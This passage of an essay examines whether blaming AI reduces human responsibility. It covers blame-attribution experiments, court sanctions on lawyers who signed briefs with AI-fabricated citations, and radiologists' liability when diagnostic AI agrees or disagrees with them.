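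People might take less care when they work with a machine, because it may weaken their sense of agency. Beyer and colleagues found that the presence of other people has this effect. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites an experiment in which people working with a robot felt less agency when they thought it was acting intentionally. Neither experiment shows whether people who feel less agency also check less.

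### Blame in a team of two

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on bank lending in which people were held more responsible when their partner was an AI than when it was another person. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blaming the AI worked.

Participants read about a team of two that processed loan applications. One member was a human employee, and the other was either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing showed which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two using sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more of it to the employee. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

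| Participants | Mistake | Employee judged | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 602 | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 13 or 14 |
| (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
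| 601 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper gives two figures for the highest average, which is why the largest gap is either 13 or 14 points.)

The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference. People went easier on themselves than on someone else, but not more so when their partner was an AI. In the study with 601 participants, they gave themselves about 8 points less than they gave another employee when the partner was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was a colleague.

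Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy, which is how free each team member seems to be to choose what to do. An AI system works within limits that other people set, so observers see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. When the 602 participants rated autonomy on similar sliders, the employee scored about 70 next to an AI and 53 next to a colleague. This gap statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference in responsibility. Two other explanations had less support. Participants thought that the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility. Working with an AI also didn't make them feel that their own worth was threatened.

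The explanation is plausible but not well established. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't preregister the studies. Recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance would have prevented them from picking a favourable analysis later. All the scenarios were imaginary and set in a bank. Participants faced no consequences for accepting 56 points of responsibility on a slider, and an employee who could lose their job over the mistake might answer differently.

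The sliders also build in the pie fallacy. Suppose an observer thinks a careless employee deserves 6 out of 10 for blame, an equally careless colleague also deserves 6, and an AI in the colleague's place deserves 3. Dividing 100 points in proportion gives the employee 50 next to the colleague and 67 next to the AI, although the employee deserves a 6 both times. So observers in the experiments may blame an AI less than they would a colleague, which makes it a worse scapegoat, without blaming the human any more.

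Participants may have had good reason to favour one team member over the other, although Nyilasy and colleagues think they had none and should have chosen an even split. Many participants probably assumed that a bank would expect its employee to supervise the software, and what a role requires beforehand affects how people judge outcomes. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, found that people judge a group member partly by whether that member made a difference to the result, and partly by how important the member seemed before anyone acted. If the bank gave the employee time and authority to overrule the AI, a larger share for the employee may be fair, but if it didn't, the same intuition produces a moral crumple zone. Nyilasy and colleagues themselves warn that employees may be unfairly blamed for faults in a model or an organisation.

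### Punishing people who took bad advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset scheme. Most first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous choice. Then 633 Americans evaluated the possible combinations of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish the decision-maker, who would lose three points for every point spent. The experimenters carried out a random selection of these punishments.

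A selfish choice made without advice drew an average of 5.4 points of punishment, a fine of about 65p. The fine fell to 52p when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice and rose to 73p when they had ignored advice to be generous.

So following bad advice was a partial excuse, which reduced the penalty by about a fifth. AI advice was no better an excuse than human advice. Evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points punishing people who had followed selfish advice from the AI and 4.35 punishing those who had followed it from a person. Leib and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that human advice would earn more leniency. They designed the experiment to detect a difference of one point, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

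Evaluators also divided 100 points of responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. People who followed selfish advice got about 64 points if the advice came from the AI and 62 if it came from a person. The gap was similar, at 2.6 points, for people who followed generous advice. The lending experiments found an effect in the same direction, but a far larger one, and Leib and colleagues describe their own analysis as exploratory. They suggest that the scale may have encouraged evaluators to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be split, whereas the punishment question was only about the decision-maker.

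The higher fine for ignoring good advice resembles the results of mock-jury studies of radiologists who disagreed with an AI. Those studies belong in the section on clinicians.

### When people do blame the machine

*Road rage against the machine* cites recent research in which people blamed intelligent machines more than other humans for identical harm. But the evidence is mixed. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, from 2025, notes that people tend to blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

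This doesn't contradict the lending experiments. A self-driving car and the human driver it is compared with each drive alone, whereas participants in the lending experiments divided responsibility between a human and an AI working together. People could judge a driverless car harshly and still hold the human mainly responsible in a shared task. They can also blame a machine without regarding it as a moral agent. *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study in which people gave AI driving assistants some responsibility but still saw them mainly as tools.

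Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe scapegoating as shifting blame onto a less powerful target, which protects more powerful people from scrutiny. Blaming an AI is therefore scapegoating only if someone else gets less blame. Killoran and Park argue that institutions can also learn from public anger at an AI system. For example, the complaint "I couldn't change what it decided" may show that the design took too much authority away from the staff.

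*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people shift more blame onto an AI when it has humanlike qualities. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to small children. For some participants, the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company, the company's AI management team and the government. Tony got 10%, compared with 6% for the AI without a personality. The company got 23% when the AI was Tony and 29% when it had no personality, although this difference only just passed a lenient statistical test.

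In another of Joo's experiments, participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. The humanlike AI again got more blame, but the company didn't get less. The company's average rating was slightly higher when the AI was humanlike (6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.6), though the difference could be due to chance. The company may have got less blame in the first experiment only because the answers had to add up to 100%. The mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues faced the same constraint.

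The wording of a story can affect blame even when the AI isn't given a name and a hobby. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, published in 2025, reports that people held the company behind an AI less responsible for its mistakes when the text described the AI as an agent. This was true even of people with more experience of AI. By contrast, Leib and colleagues told their evaluators that the AI produced text by predicting the next word, which hardly suggests an agent who could be blamed.

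### Judging oneself and judging others

People may accept the excuse more readily when it is their own. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants in total. In one, people imagined that either they or someone called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $8. An AI adviser called Delphi had already labelled this split either ethical or unethical. Participants then rated the choice from −50 (very bad, or deserving a lot of blame) to 50.

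When Delphi had approved, participants rated themselves at −12 and Riley at −21. When Delphi had disapproved, they rated themselves more harshly than Riley, at −18 compared with −13. So they were lenient towards themselves only when they could cite the AI's approval. In another of the studies, participants were similarly lenient towards a selfish person of their own gender, but only if the AI had approved.

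In a third scenario, a self-driving car hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "assertive" driving mode. Participants judged themselves slightly less harshly than another owner, at −33 compared with −36. Across this scenario and one where the car avoided an accident, they also thought the car was more aware and capable when it was their own. Dong and Bocian suggest that people see more agency in an AI when it suits them.

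The sharing experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show that an AI makes a better excuse than a friend. In the lending experiments, which compared AI and human partners, people were no more lenient towards themselves with an AI than with a colleague. The situations also differ, because people in the sharing experiments had Delphi's explicit approval for the selfish choice, while the bank's employees didn't know which team member had made the mistake.

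### How much the human could do

Observers also pay attention to the human's role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 young adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that had underweighted mitigating evidence. In one account, the AI only searched for documents. In another, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

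Participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when the AI only searched, 4.4 when it made a recommendation, and 3.9 when it did most of the analysis. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. They rated the reviewer and the AI on separate scales, so one rating didn't have to fall when the other rose.

This result, which at first looks like the best experimental evidence for the excuse, has another possible explanation. The three accounts also differed in how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could step in, so participants may simply have been applying the ordinary rule that people are less responsible for what they couldn't control. That is fair mitigation, and it doesn't require assuming that the AI shares the blame. Because the study's records are incomplete, Liu and Li also can't establish why 18 of the 318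 people they recruited or screened dropped out of the sample, or whether any of the 18 had already read a scenario.

Liu and Li's result also suggests a loophole. If observers blame a reviewer less for confirming an AI's work after a superficial look, they should ask who decided that the look would be superficial. An employer may have set a time limit, as with the surveyor, or the reviewer may have had plenty of time and chosen not to use it. The excuse depends on this difference, but a brief account of the case might not reveal it, and none of the scenarios tested it.

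### What the excuse is worth

Blaming the AI seems to persuade the person making the excuse more than it persuades anyone else. Dong and Bocian's participants accepted the excuse more readily for themselves than for Riley, and observers in the advice and lending experiments were no more lenient toward people who relied on an AI than toward those who relied on a person. A company may gain more from the excuse than its users do, at least if it can get people to think of its product as an agent and they treat responsibility as a fixed total.

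This gap between how people judge themselves and how observers judge them can matter before any harm occurs. Someone deciding whether to check an AI's draft may think "I can always say the software got it wrong" and find that excuse convincing because they imagine judging it themselves. A client, an employer or a jury may be less forgiving, in which case people who skip checks for this reason overestimate how well the excuse will protect them. These experiments did not test that prediction. The blame studies gave participants no work to check, and the dice experiments measured honesty without asking whether people expected to escape blame.

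## Lawyers who signed AI-drafted briefs

A lawyer who files an invented citation often has to explain to a judge, in writing, how it got there. Court rulings therefore show how judges respond to the excuse when real penalties are at stake, which the experiments on blame could not show. They also show that a judge can reject an explanation as a defence but still impose a lighter penalty because of it.

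### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to papers filed in US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs or files a brief certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. This certification must rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the lawyer is promising to have looked into the law as well as to believe what the brief says about it. The US District Court for the District of Kansas quotes the rule's text in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026).

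The standard is objective, as it was for the farmer with the hayrick. A lawyer who sincerely believed the cases were real still breaks the rule if a competent lawyer would have checked them. Using AI doesn't break the rule, as long as a lawyer who signs the brief has verified the output.

Courts call the duty non-delegable, meaning it stays with the signer even when someone else does the work. The main authority is the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*. Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, quotes its reasoning that a lawyer who signs tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". If lawyers could leave that judgment to a trusted subordinate, a judge would learn very little from the signature.

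American courts disagree about how serious a lawyer's misconduct must be to justify Rule 11 sanctions when a judge raises the problem without a request from the other side. In that situation, the lawyer loses the usual chance to withdraw the brief before facing sanctions. The federal appeals court in New York requires a finding of bad faith, and the one covering California has said that the conduct should usually be close to contempt of court. Honest carelessness can therefore be a defence in those courts. The Kansas court rejected that approach. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes abolishing the bad-faith requirement and spelling out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves.

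The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in New York. Chief Judge Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (2026) that the brief cited seven nonexistent cases. One of the invented opinions listed a real judge on the panel. The Associated Press headline began "Lawyers blame ChatGPT for tricking them". The court imposed a $5,000 sanction and found bad faith, because the lawyers kept defending the cases after their opponents said they couldn't find them.

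### Five signatures on one brief

*Lexos* was a dispute over patents for changing the image of a cursor on a website. Overstock, the defendant, asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Lexos's reply, filed in July 2025, contained 11 sets of errors. It attributed invented quotations to real cases, cited one case for roughly the opposite of what it held, and relied twice on a nonexistent case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The docket number given for *Hockett* belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge in *Lexos*, had decided.

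Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT twice while drafting the brief. The first time, he wanted to find helpful cases quickly. The second time, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law. He checked none of the results and didn't tell his colleagues where they came from. Four other lawyers signed the brief.

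Judge Robinson ordered all five to explain themselves under penalty of perjury. She found on 2 February 2026 that each of them had broken Rule 11, and admonished them all publicly. The other penalties differed:

| Lawyer and role | Explanation | Court's answer | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth, drafter | He was new to ChatGPT, his mother and aunt were dying, and he had meant to check | He could have asked for more time or for a colleague's help | $5,000; removal from the case; a report to his state disciplinary authorities; a certificate of new checking procedures |
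| Joe, lead lawyer | He never looked at the brief, and his firm banned AI | He need not have signed, and a ban is not a check | $3,000; a certificate of new checking procedures |
| Kula, senior lawyer | He was working on a different motion, then went on holiday abroad | He signed without reading | $3,000 |
| Cooper, local counsel | He read the brief, saw nothing suspicious and relied on the drafters | Blind reliance hands over a duty that he had to keep | $1,000 |
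| Doell, junior lawyer | He corrected typing errors and exhibit numbers, and nobody expected him to review the law | His superiors put him in an "untenable position", but he still signed without a reasonable inquiry | None |

Seth also told the court that about 95% of the brief was human work. Judge Robinson compared the original with the corrected version and found that, apart from generic references to the legal test, every citation had come from ChatGPT and was defective. The remaining text was generic or unsupported by any authority. The percentage was therefore a poor measure of the harm, because the brief relied on the invented material to persuade her.

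All five said they had not realized that this brief might cite invented cases. The court thought they should have, because by then hundreds of similar incidents had appeared, newspapers had covered them, and bar associations in both states where Seth was licensed had issued guidance. The court even treated Seth's inexperience as an aggravating factor, because he had chosen to rely on a tool he didn't understand.

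### One duty each, different penalties

Seth asked the court to spare the other four, saying he alone was to blame. If responsibility were a fixed amount, as the pie fallacy assumes, his taking all of it would have left none for them. Judge Robinson accepted that he was the most at fault but still sanctioned three of the others.

She could do this without contradiction because breach and sanction are separate questions under Rule 11. To decide whether there was a breach, the court asks whether each signer made a reasonable inquiry. A co-signer's conduct does not excuse a signer unless it made the signer's own inquiry reasonable. The court compares the lawyers' fault only afterwards, when it chooses a sanction, which must be no more than is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position.

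Even then, the judge wasn't dividing up a fixed sum. The fines came to $12,000, but nothing in her reasoning suggests that she started from that total or that Seth paid less because four colleagues had signed. In a California case from December 2025, *N.Z. v. Fenix International*, the drafter paid $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed paid $10,000. The co-counsel's firm normally checked contributions from other firms but had made an exception for someone it knew well. If sanctions depended only on each person's contribution to the error, the drafter would presumably have paid more.

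The lawyers' responses also affected their penalties. Cooper had read the brief, admitted that checking it was his job, and volunteered not to sponsor out-of-state lawyers for a year. Joe and Kula had read nothing and accepted no responsibility, and each paid three times as much as Cooper. Doell's treatment looks like the fair mitigation described earlier. His penalty was reduced because he had the least authority and his seniors had told him to make only limited edits, but this did not make his certification of the brief honest.

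A firm can assign one lawyer to check a brief's citations, if that lawyer is also the one who signs it. Judge Robinson noted that the other lawyers "did not have to sign", in answer to the objection that requiring every signer to check would waste the client's money by having five lawyers look up the same citations.

This doesn't remove all the duplication. The Kansas court lets an out-of-state lawyer appear only alongside a local one, who must also sign the papers. The local lawyer's check is most valuable when the drafter is careless. It may be redundant otherwise, but the court can't tell in advance which drafters are careful.

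### Blaming the new law clerk

The senior lawyer in *Lifetime Well* had a better argument than anyone in *Lexos* because she had asked someone to check the citations. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, was defending an online retailer in Pennsylvania against a trademark claim over a hearing aid. She told a new law clerk, a recent law graduate, to "double confirm" the citations, and the clerk assured her it was done. The clerk had used AI research tools without telling the firm. The motion contained at least eight defective citations, including inaccurate quotations and cases that didn't support the points made.

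Anderson argued that she could reasonably assume a graduate of a nationally recognised law school would know better. Judge Kearney disagreed, because Rule 11 made Anderson responsible for the final check no matter how her office divided its work, and Anderson hadn't read the cases herself.

Anderson's later conduct also counted against her. The opposing side pointed out an invented quotation, and on the same day her staff caught the clerk using undisclosed AI in two other cases. Anderson still didn't recheck the motion, and a week later she filed another brief supporting it. When the court demanded an explanation, the clerk produced a spreadsheet justifying each citation, and the firm ran the spreadsheet through AI detectors. In her account to the court, Anderson never said she had opened the cited cases.

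She also blamed the deadline, which left three business days, including Halloween and Election Day. Kearney replied that the dispute had begun in July and that her client had already contacted the firm in mid-October.

Anderson fired the clerk and introduced a policy of immediate dismissal for using AI. The judge called the dismissal "a misallocation of responsibility". The clerk was partly to blame, having secretly used AI in three cases, but the firm had emphasized its most junior person's failure over its own lack of supervision. The judge ordered Anderson to pay a $4,000 fine to a legal charity from her own money and to send his ruling to the judges and lawyers in the clerk's two other cases.

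Her local counsel, Jeffrey Goldin, had signed without reading the cases. He admitted this, took a course and arranged to receive future drafts at least 48 hours before filing, with copies of every authority. He paid no fine, but he had to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' association. Cooper's lapse in Kansas was much the same, and the two judges, ruling a week apart, agreed completely about the duty, but Cooper had to pay $1,000.

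### Leaving out the AI

In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh avoided mentioning AI for as long as she could. She had signed a reply brief in an appeal over whether a colleague deserved sanctions for failing to investigate a client's claims. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. One fabricated quotation, attributed to the Supreme Court, was about when Rule 11 sanctions are appropriate.

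Hersh first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the court pressed her, she named several legal databases. The judges checked the databases' summaries of the cases and found none of the quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and fined her $2,500, adding that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank.

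*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an American federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not disclose that its invented quotations came from an AI platform. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

Neither lawyer blamed the AI. Under Rule 11 and similar rules, blaming the AI comes close to confessing a violation, because a signer who had looked up the cases would have known that the AI was wrong. Lawyers who understand this have a reason to blame something else. Doing so makes their later accounts less honest, and it wasted a lot of the Fifth Circuit's time.

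After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a special rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments pointed out that lawyers already had to submit accurate papers. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, it acknowledged that the problem had since grown but still thought its existing powers were enough. It sanctioned Hersh under an appellate rule on conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar" and its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

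The court was probably right that the proposal would have added no new duty. A lawyer willing to sign a brief without reading it could do the same with a certificate. The better argument for a certificate is that it reminds a careless lawyer to check the brief when filing it. This argument is discussed later, with signature rules in other fields.

### The excuses in court records

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, draws on dozens of cases in which lawyers gave courts a formal explanation. Most of the explanations it reproduces fall into four groups, and some lawyers used more than one:

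| Excuse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Someone else drafted it | A freelance paralegal in Florida; a lawyer hired by the day in Hawaii; an "experienced and credentialed" brief writer in Arizona |
| The technology failed | An internet outage before a midnight deadline in Michigan; editing software in Washington, DC; malware in New York |
| I was under strain | A three-day deadline in Indiana; a husband's recent death in New York |
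| I didn't know AI invents things | A "naïve understanding of the technology" in South Carolina; a California lawyer who later received a $10,000 fine |

(A Californian who described his AI-written petition as a "legal experiment" fits none of them.)

The reporters found that lawyers most often blame their assistants. Because the reporters chose cases with interesting explanations, their sample can't show how common each excuse is among all lawyers, but it suggests that the usual scapegoat is a person with less power, followed by the AI.

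Blaming an assistant explains how the error got into the draft but not why the signer left it there. The Florida lawyer, who was working unpaid in an unfamiliar area of law, read the paralegal's draft but didn't look up the authorities it cited. Ignorance, as Thompson pointed out, excuses only someone who had no good reason to know better. A lawyer could plausibly have been surprised by an invented case in early 2023. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit said such ignorance was "certainly no longer" an excuse, if it ever had been.

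A bereaved lawyer deserves more sympathy than one who was saving time, and may be much less blameworthy. But the client and the court receive the same false citation from both. A lawyer under strain can usually ask for an extension or let a colleague sign, though both are harder to arrange in a small practice than judges sometimes imply.

Some technical faults could be a complete defence. If malware had changed a brief after its author checked it, the author would be in the same position as the surveyor whose corrections a software fault later undid. The New York lawyer made a similar claim, that the document on file differed from the one he had prepared. But he also said he did not know that AI research tools could fabricate cases, so it is doubtful that he had checked for fabrications. The lawyer in Washington conceded ignoring the research tool's warning to verify its citations.

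### Checking the other side's citations

Some judges now expect lawyers to catch fake citations in their opponents' papers too. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California custody dispute over a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed court order that cited the same cases, and the trial judge adopted it. The second lawyer's client appealed because the order relied on the fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order without checking it.

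In other cases, a lawyer's only failure was not noticing the opposing side's fabrications. The court that fined a California lawyer $10,000 refused to award legal fees to the opposing side, which hadn't spotted the fabrications either. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. His objection has some merit, because those lawyers certified nothing false to the court, but it doesn't apply to the lawyer in the dog case, who submitted a false certificate.

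These decisions give more people a duty to check citations without reducing the duty of the lawyer who signed. In practice, though, a drafter who knows that the other side will check every citation may feel less need to do so.

### England and the rulings of autumn 2026

English courts have been no more receptive. In a case reported in November 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent, and two senior High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian's report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), attributes the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, she may not have meant to use an AI tool at all. A duty to look up every authority would cover such a case, but a rule that applied only to lawyers who knew they were using AI might not.

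The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 cases across the UK by October, including suspected ones, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of citation mistakes, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

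Richard Rollo, who signed an AI-revised brief in a Delaware dispute over legal fees, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he could not plead ignorance. Brinsa reports that he was leading a test of an AI search tool, used it to help draft and condense the arguments, and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. When the other side exposed fabrications in the brief, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote that a lawyer can't fulfill their duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

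Delaware's version of Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The vice chancellor ordered the firm to explain its training and supervision. In November she fined Rollo $2,500 and decided not to penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

Other recent penalties vary widely. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A magistrate judge in Delaware's federal court found three lawyers in breach but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third lawyer, who was local counsel, had received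 the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. In August, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) only warned a lawyer because he appreciated how serious his mistake was.

Judges have good reason to reward candour, since it gets them an honest account and saves them the kind of search the Fifth Circuit had to make. But a lawyer who expects leniency after an apology has less to fear from filing an unchecked brief, and the standard apology, with a new AI policy attached, is now easy to copy.

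### What the case count shows about deterrence

The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of these cases since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The trend seems to have turned since February, when the Fifth Circuit said the problem was "getting worse—not better".

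Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for this, though it could also mean that sanctions are working. If Charlotin is right, lawyers may be checking as little as before and filing fewer errors only because the models make fewer. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. The Fifth Circuit noted that false quotations from real cases were replacing invented cases, and a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss a false quotation.

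The fall is also partly due to timing. Rollo filed his brief in January 2026 and was fined in November, so recent rulings can reflect what lawyers did many months earlier. Older cases also keep entering the database. It grew from 1,522 cases at the end of May to 2,334 in late November, but only 493 of the 812 added cases date from the third and fourth quarters. Unless June had unusually many cases, many of the other 319 were late additions, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise too.

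Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a court ignored. It also can't show how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed without incident. A stable number of cases could therefore mean that lawyers' care had improved or declined, depending on whether their use of AI had doubled or halved.

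Most people in the US cases in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford quoted in Willison (2025). Courts can sanction them too, but they have no law licence to lose. Of the 50 newest cases in the database at the end of May 2026, 30 involved people without a lawyer and 20 involved lawyers. Only two of those 20 had led to a monetary penalty by then, although several were still pending.

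A better test of deterrence would compare how many citations the same lawyers verified before and after a sanction in their own court. Individual histories are only weak evidence. Eight months before *Fletcher*, another judge had found Hersh reckless in a different case but did not fine her, because he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour.

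## Clinicians who use diagnostic AI

A missed diagnosis is much weaker evidence of carelessness than an invented case in a signed legal brief, because a clinician can check carefully and still harm a patient. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by looking it up, but a radiologist who looks at a scan again may still miss what is there, and an AI system that disagrees with the radiologist may be wrong.

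*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes Germany, like the United States, moving away from letting medical custom set the standard of care, aшift also seen in Britain. In both Germany and the United States, the question is increasingly what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. American juries answer it by choosing between experts hired by the opposing sides, while German judges rely heavily on independent experts appointed by the court.

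AI could raise or lower the standard of care, as it could for the surveyor. A reliable tool may justify a lighter check. But the tool is also one of the resources available, so a doctor who dismisses its warning or works without it may fall below the standard, even if the same conduct would once have met it.

### One missed bleed

Suppose a patient has a CT scan after a fall. It shows a small bleed in the brain, but the radiologist reports the scan as clear, and the patient suffers permanent damage.

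When a radiologist and an AI both miss a bleed, the AI's result doesn't settle whether the radiologist was careful. A radiologist who read the images properly and missed a subtle bleed may not have been negligent, but the same would be true without the AI. One who only glanced at the images because the AI had found nothing was probably careless, unless the tool's record was good enough to justify a lighter reading. A careless radiologist is liable if a proper reading would have revealed the bleed.

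If the AI had flagged the bleed, a reasonable radiologist would have acted on the warning, at least by looking again at the marked area. After doing so, a careful radiologist may still conclude that the flag is a false alarm.

If the hospital had no AI, the patient could argue that it should have had one. Wide use elsewhere would support the argument, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that it could succeed even before most hospitals had bought the tool. But in that case the tugs' owner was held liable for the missing radios, and here too the failure may be the hospital's, not the radiologist's. The patient would also have to show that the tool would have caught this particular bleed. It is hard to say which tools have become customary. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 81% of American doctors now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, but that figure covers every professional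 use, not just diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA) lists liability for not using AI among the issues states need to address.

How much weight a flag deserves depends on how often the tool is wrong. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared how well AI services working alone and radiologists with AI assistance detected intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), a bleed inside the skull. The radiologists found 98.9% of the bleeds and the AI found 95.9%. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the AI missed 45, but no bleed was missed by both. The AI also raised a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists.

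At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the AI flags about 114 of the 900 normal scans, as well as the one bleed that the radiologist misses. So when the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist doesn't see one, the radiologist is right about 114 times for every time they are wrong, but only the patient whose bleed they missed has any reason to sue. If the AI raised false alarms on only 1% of normal scans, the ratio would be about nine to one, and a radiologist would need a better reason to overrule it.

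### Jurors and the AI that was right

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* on how jurors might judge such disagreements. More than 1,300 people considered two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed signs of lung cancer, and the patient died after treatment came too late. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether there was an AI, what it had found, and whether the jurors learned its error rate. The brain-bleed case produced these results:

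| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the fifth version, jurors learned that the AI had found the bleed and also how often its flags were wrong. They were more lenient than jurors who didn't know the error rate. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

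An AI making the same mistake gave the radiologist at best a weak excuse. It reduced the share of jurors siding with the patient by about six percentage points, which is small enough to be chance in groups of this size. When the AI had correctly disagreed with the radiologist, the share rose by about 17 points. Some of that increase may be fair, since a flag is a reason to look harder. But jurors who hear about one correct flag don't automatically hear about the false alarms the radiologist rightly dismissed.

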